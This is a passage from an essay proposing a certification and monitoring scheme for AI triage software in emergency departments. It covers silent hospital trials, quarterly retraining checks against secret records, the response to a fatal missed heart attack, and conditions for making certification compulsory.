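Each of the other 37 hospitals runs the program silently for two weeks before using it. Each hospital sees only about 105 urgent patients in that time, too few to verify a 1% limit. But if a faulty connection made the program miss one urgent patient in ten, the hospital would almost certainly notice.

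The certificate could read:

> Version 4.2 ranks adults in emergency departments, and a nurse must check every ranking. In tests on 1,700 urgent patients from ten hospitals, it ranked seven dangerously low. It met the limits for all the listed groups. This certificate does not cover children, pregnant patients, telephone calls or decisions to send patients home. It lasts two years, or until the vendor makes a change outside its approved plan.

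If the assessment and trial cost $600,000, a vendor with 40 hospitals would have to recover $15,000 from each, while a competitor with three would have to recover $200,000 from each. The scheme could lower this cost by testing every vendor's program on the same secret set of patient records. It could also offer small vendors a provisional certificate for up to three hospitals after the records test. Until a vendor could afford the trial, nurses would rank each patient before seeing the program's answer.

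### Monitoring and quarterly updates

The 40 hospitals treat about 27,000 urgent patients a quarter, far more than any test before release could include. Each hospital compares the program's first ranking with what doctors later found, and reports every serious miss, even if a nurse corrected it. If the true rate of serious misses is 0.5%, the certifier should expect about 135 reports a quarter.

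Each hospital should have three or four misses a quarter. The certifier investigates any hospital that reports ten or more. Chance alone would produce a count that high at one of the 40 hospitals only about once in ten quarters. If the miss rate at one hospital rose to 2%, the certifier would catch it within a quarter about 86% of the time. The certifier also needs to visit any hospital that reports no misses for several quarters, because it may have stopped looking for them.

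The vendor's approved plan lets it retrain the program every quarter on newer records of the same kind. Before each release, the certifier runs the new version on the secret records, applies the same limits, and compares the results with those of version 4.2, so small declines can't build up unnoticed. The vendor learns only whether it passed. The certifier also replaces a quarter of the records each time, because a vendor could gradually fit its program to a test that stayed the same.

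The first three updates pass. In the fourth, the vendor replaces the language model that reads the nurses' notes and extends the program to patients aged 12 and over. Neither change is in the plan, so the new model needs the full records test and another hospital trial, and the program needs a separate test set and limits for the younger patients. Meanwhile, hospitals can keep using the previous version, which is still certified. This makes a new assessment less painful for the vendor and gives it less reason to disguise a major change as a minor one.

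### After a serious missed case

Suppose a man with diabetes has a heart attack without chest pain. The triage software assigns him the lowest urgency level, the nurse accepts this, and he dies after waiting three hours. The hospital must report the case within a day, and the vendor must preserve the exact software version and data involved.

One death doesn't prove that the program breaks its limits, because a 1% limit allows some misses. So the certifier looks for similar patients at all 40 hospitals. It finds 200 who had heart attacks without chest pain, and the program missed 12 of them. At its usual miss rate of 0.5%, it would have missed about one, so it is clearly worse at detecting heart attacks without chest pain.

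Within a week, the certifier restricts the certificate, so nurses must rank patients with diabetes, breathlessness or unexplained sweating without the program. Every hospital and insurer can see the restriction in the register. The vendor has 60 days to correct the fault and can appeal to people who took no part in the decision, but the restriction remains in force meanwhile. If the vendor concealed the fault, the certifier withdraws the certificate.

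A separate reviewer examines why the original assessment missed the problem, since the certifier would otherwise be judging its own work. The technical committee then adds heart attacks without chest pain to the tests for every vendor, which also helps keep the standard current. The man's family can still sue, and the certificate counts only as evidence.

### When to make the certificate compulsory

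A government should first check that the scheme can support a legal duty. The European Union acknowledged in its July 2026 amendment that the delays to the AI Act's standards and assessment arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. For triage software, reasonable signs of readiness would be:

- Two assessors who examine the same program separately reach the same decision at least nine times out of ten.
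- Assessors find at least 80% of the faults that the scheme plants in test programs.
- Vendors wait less than six months for a decision, and there are enough assessors for every vendor on the market.
- Small vendors with good products pass at about the same rate as large ones.

The exact thresholds are debatable, but the government should publish them when the voluntary scheme begins. Otherwise, vendors can always argue that the scheme needs more time.

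The government also needs evidence that voluntary participation is not enough. It could act if, after three years, more than one in ten emergency patients still went to hospitals with uncertified programs, or if those programs had clearly higher rates of serious misses. Comparing those rates requires reports from hospitals that use uncertified programs, so a reporting duty should come first. The selection effect matters less here than in most comparisons, because a program that misses too many patients is dangerous whatever the reason its vendor stayed out. To judge whether compulsory assessment would also make programs safer, the government could count the applicants that failed at first, fixed the fault and then passed.

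If uncertified programs are causing harm but there are too few assessors, the government should make certification compulsory for the largest vendors first and pay to train more assessors. It shouldn't wait for every sign of readiness when one failure could kill thousands of people, because an imperfect compulsory test, with a regulator able to stop the system, is better than several more years of voluntary trials. For triage software, the government could announce the requirement 18 months ahead and accept existing certificates until they expire.
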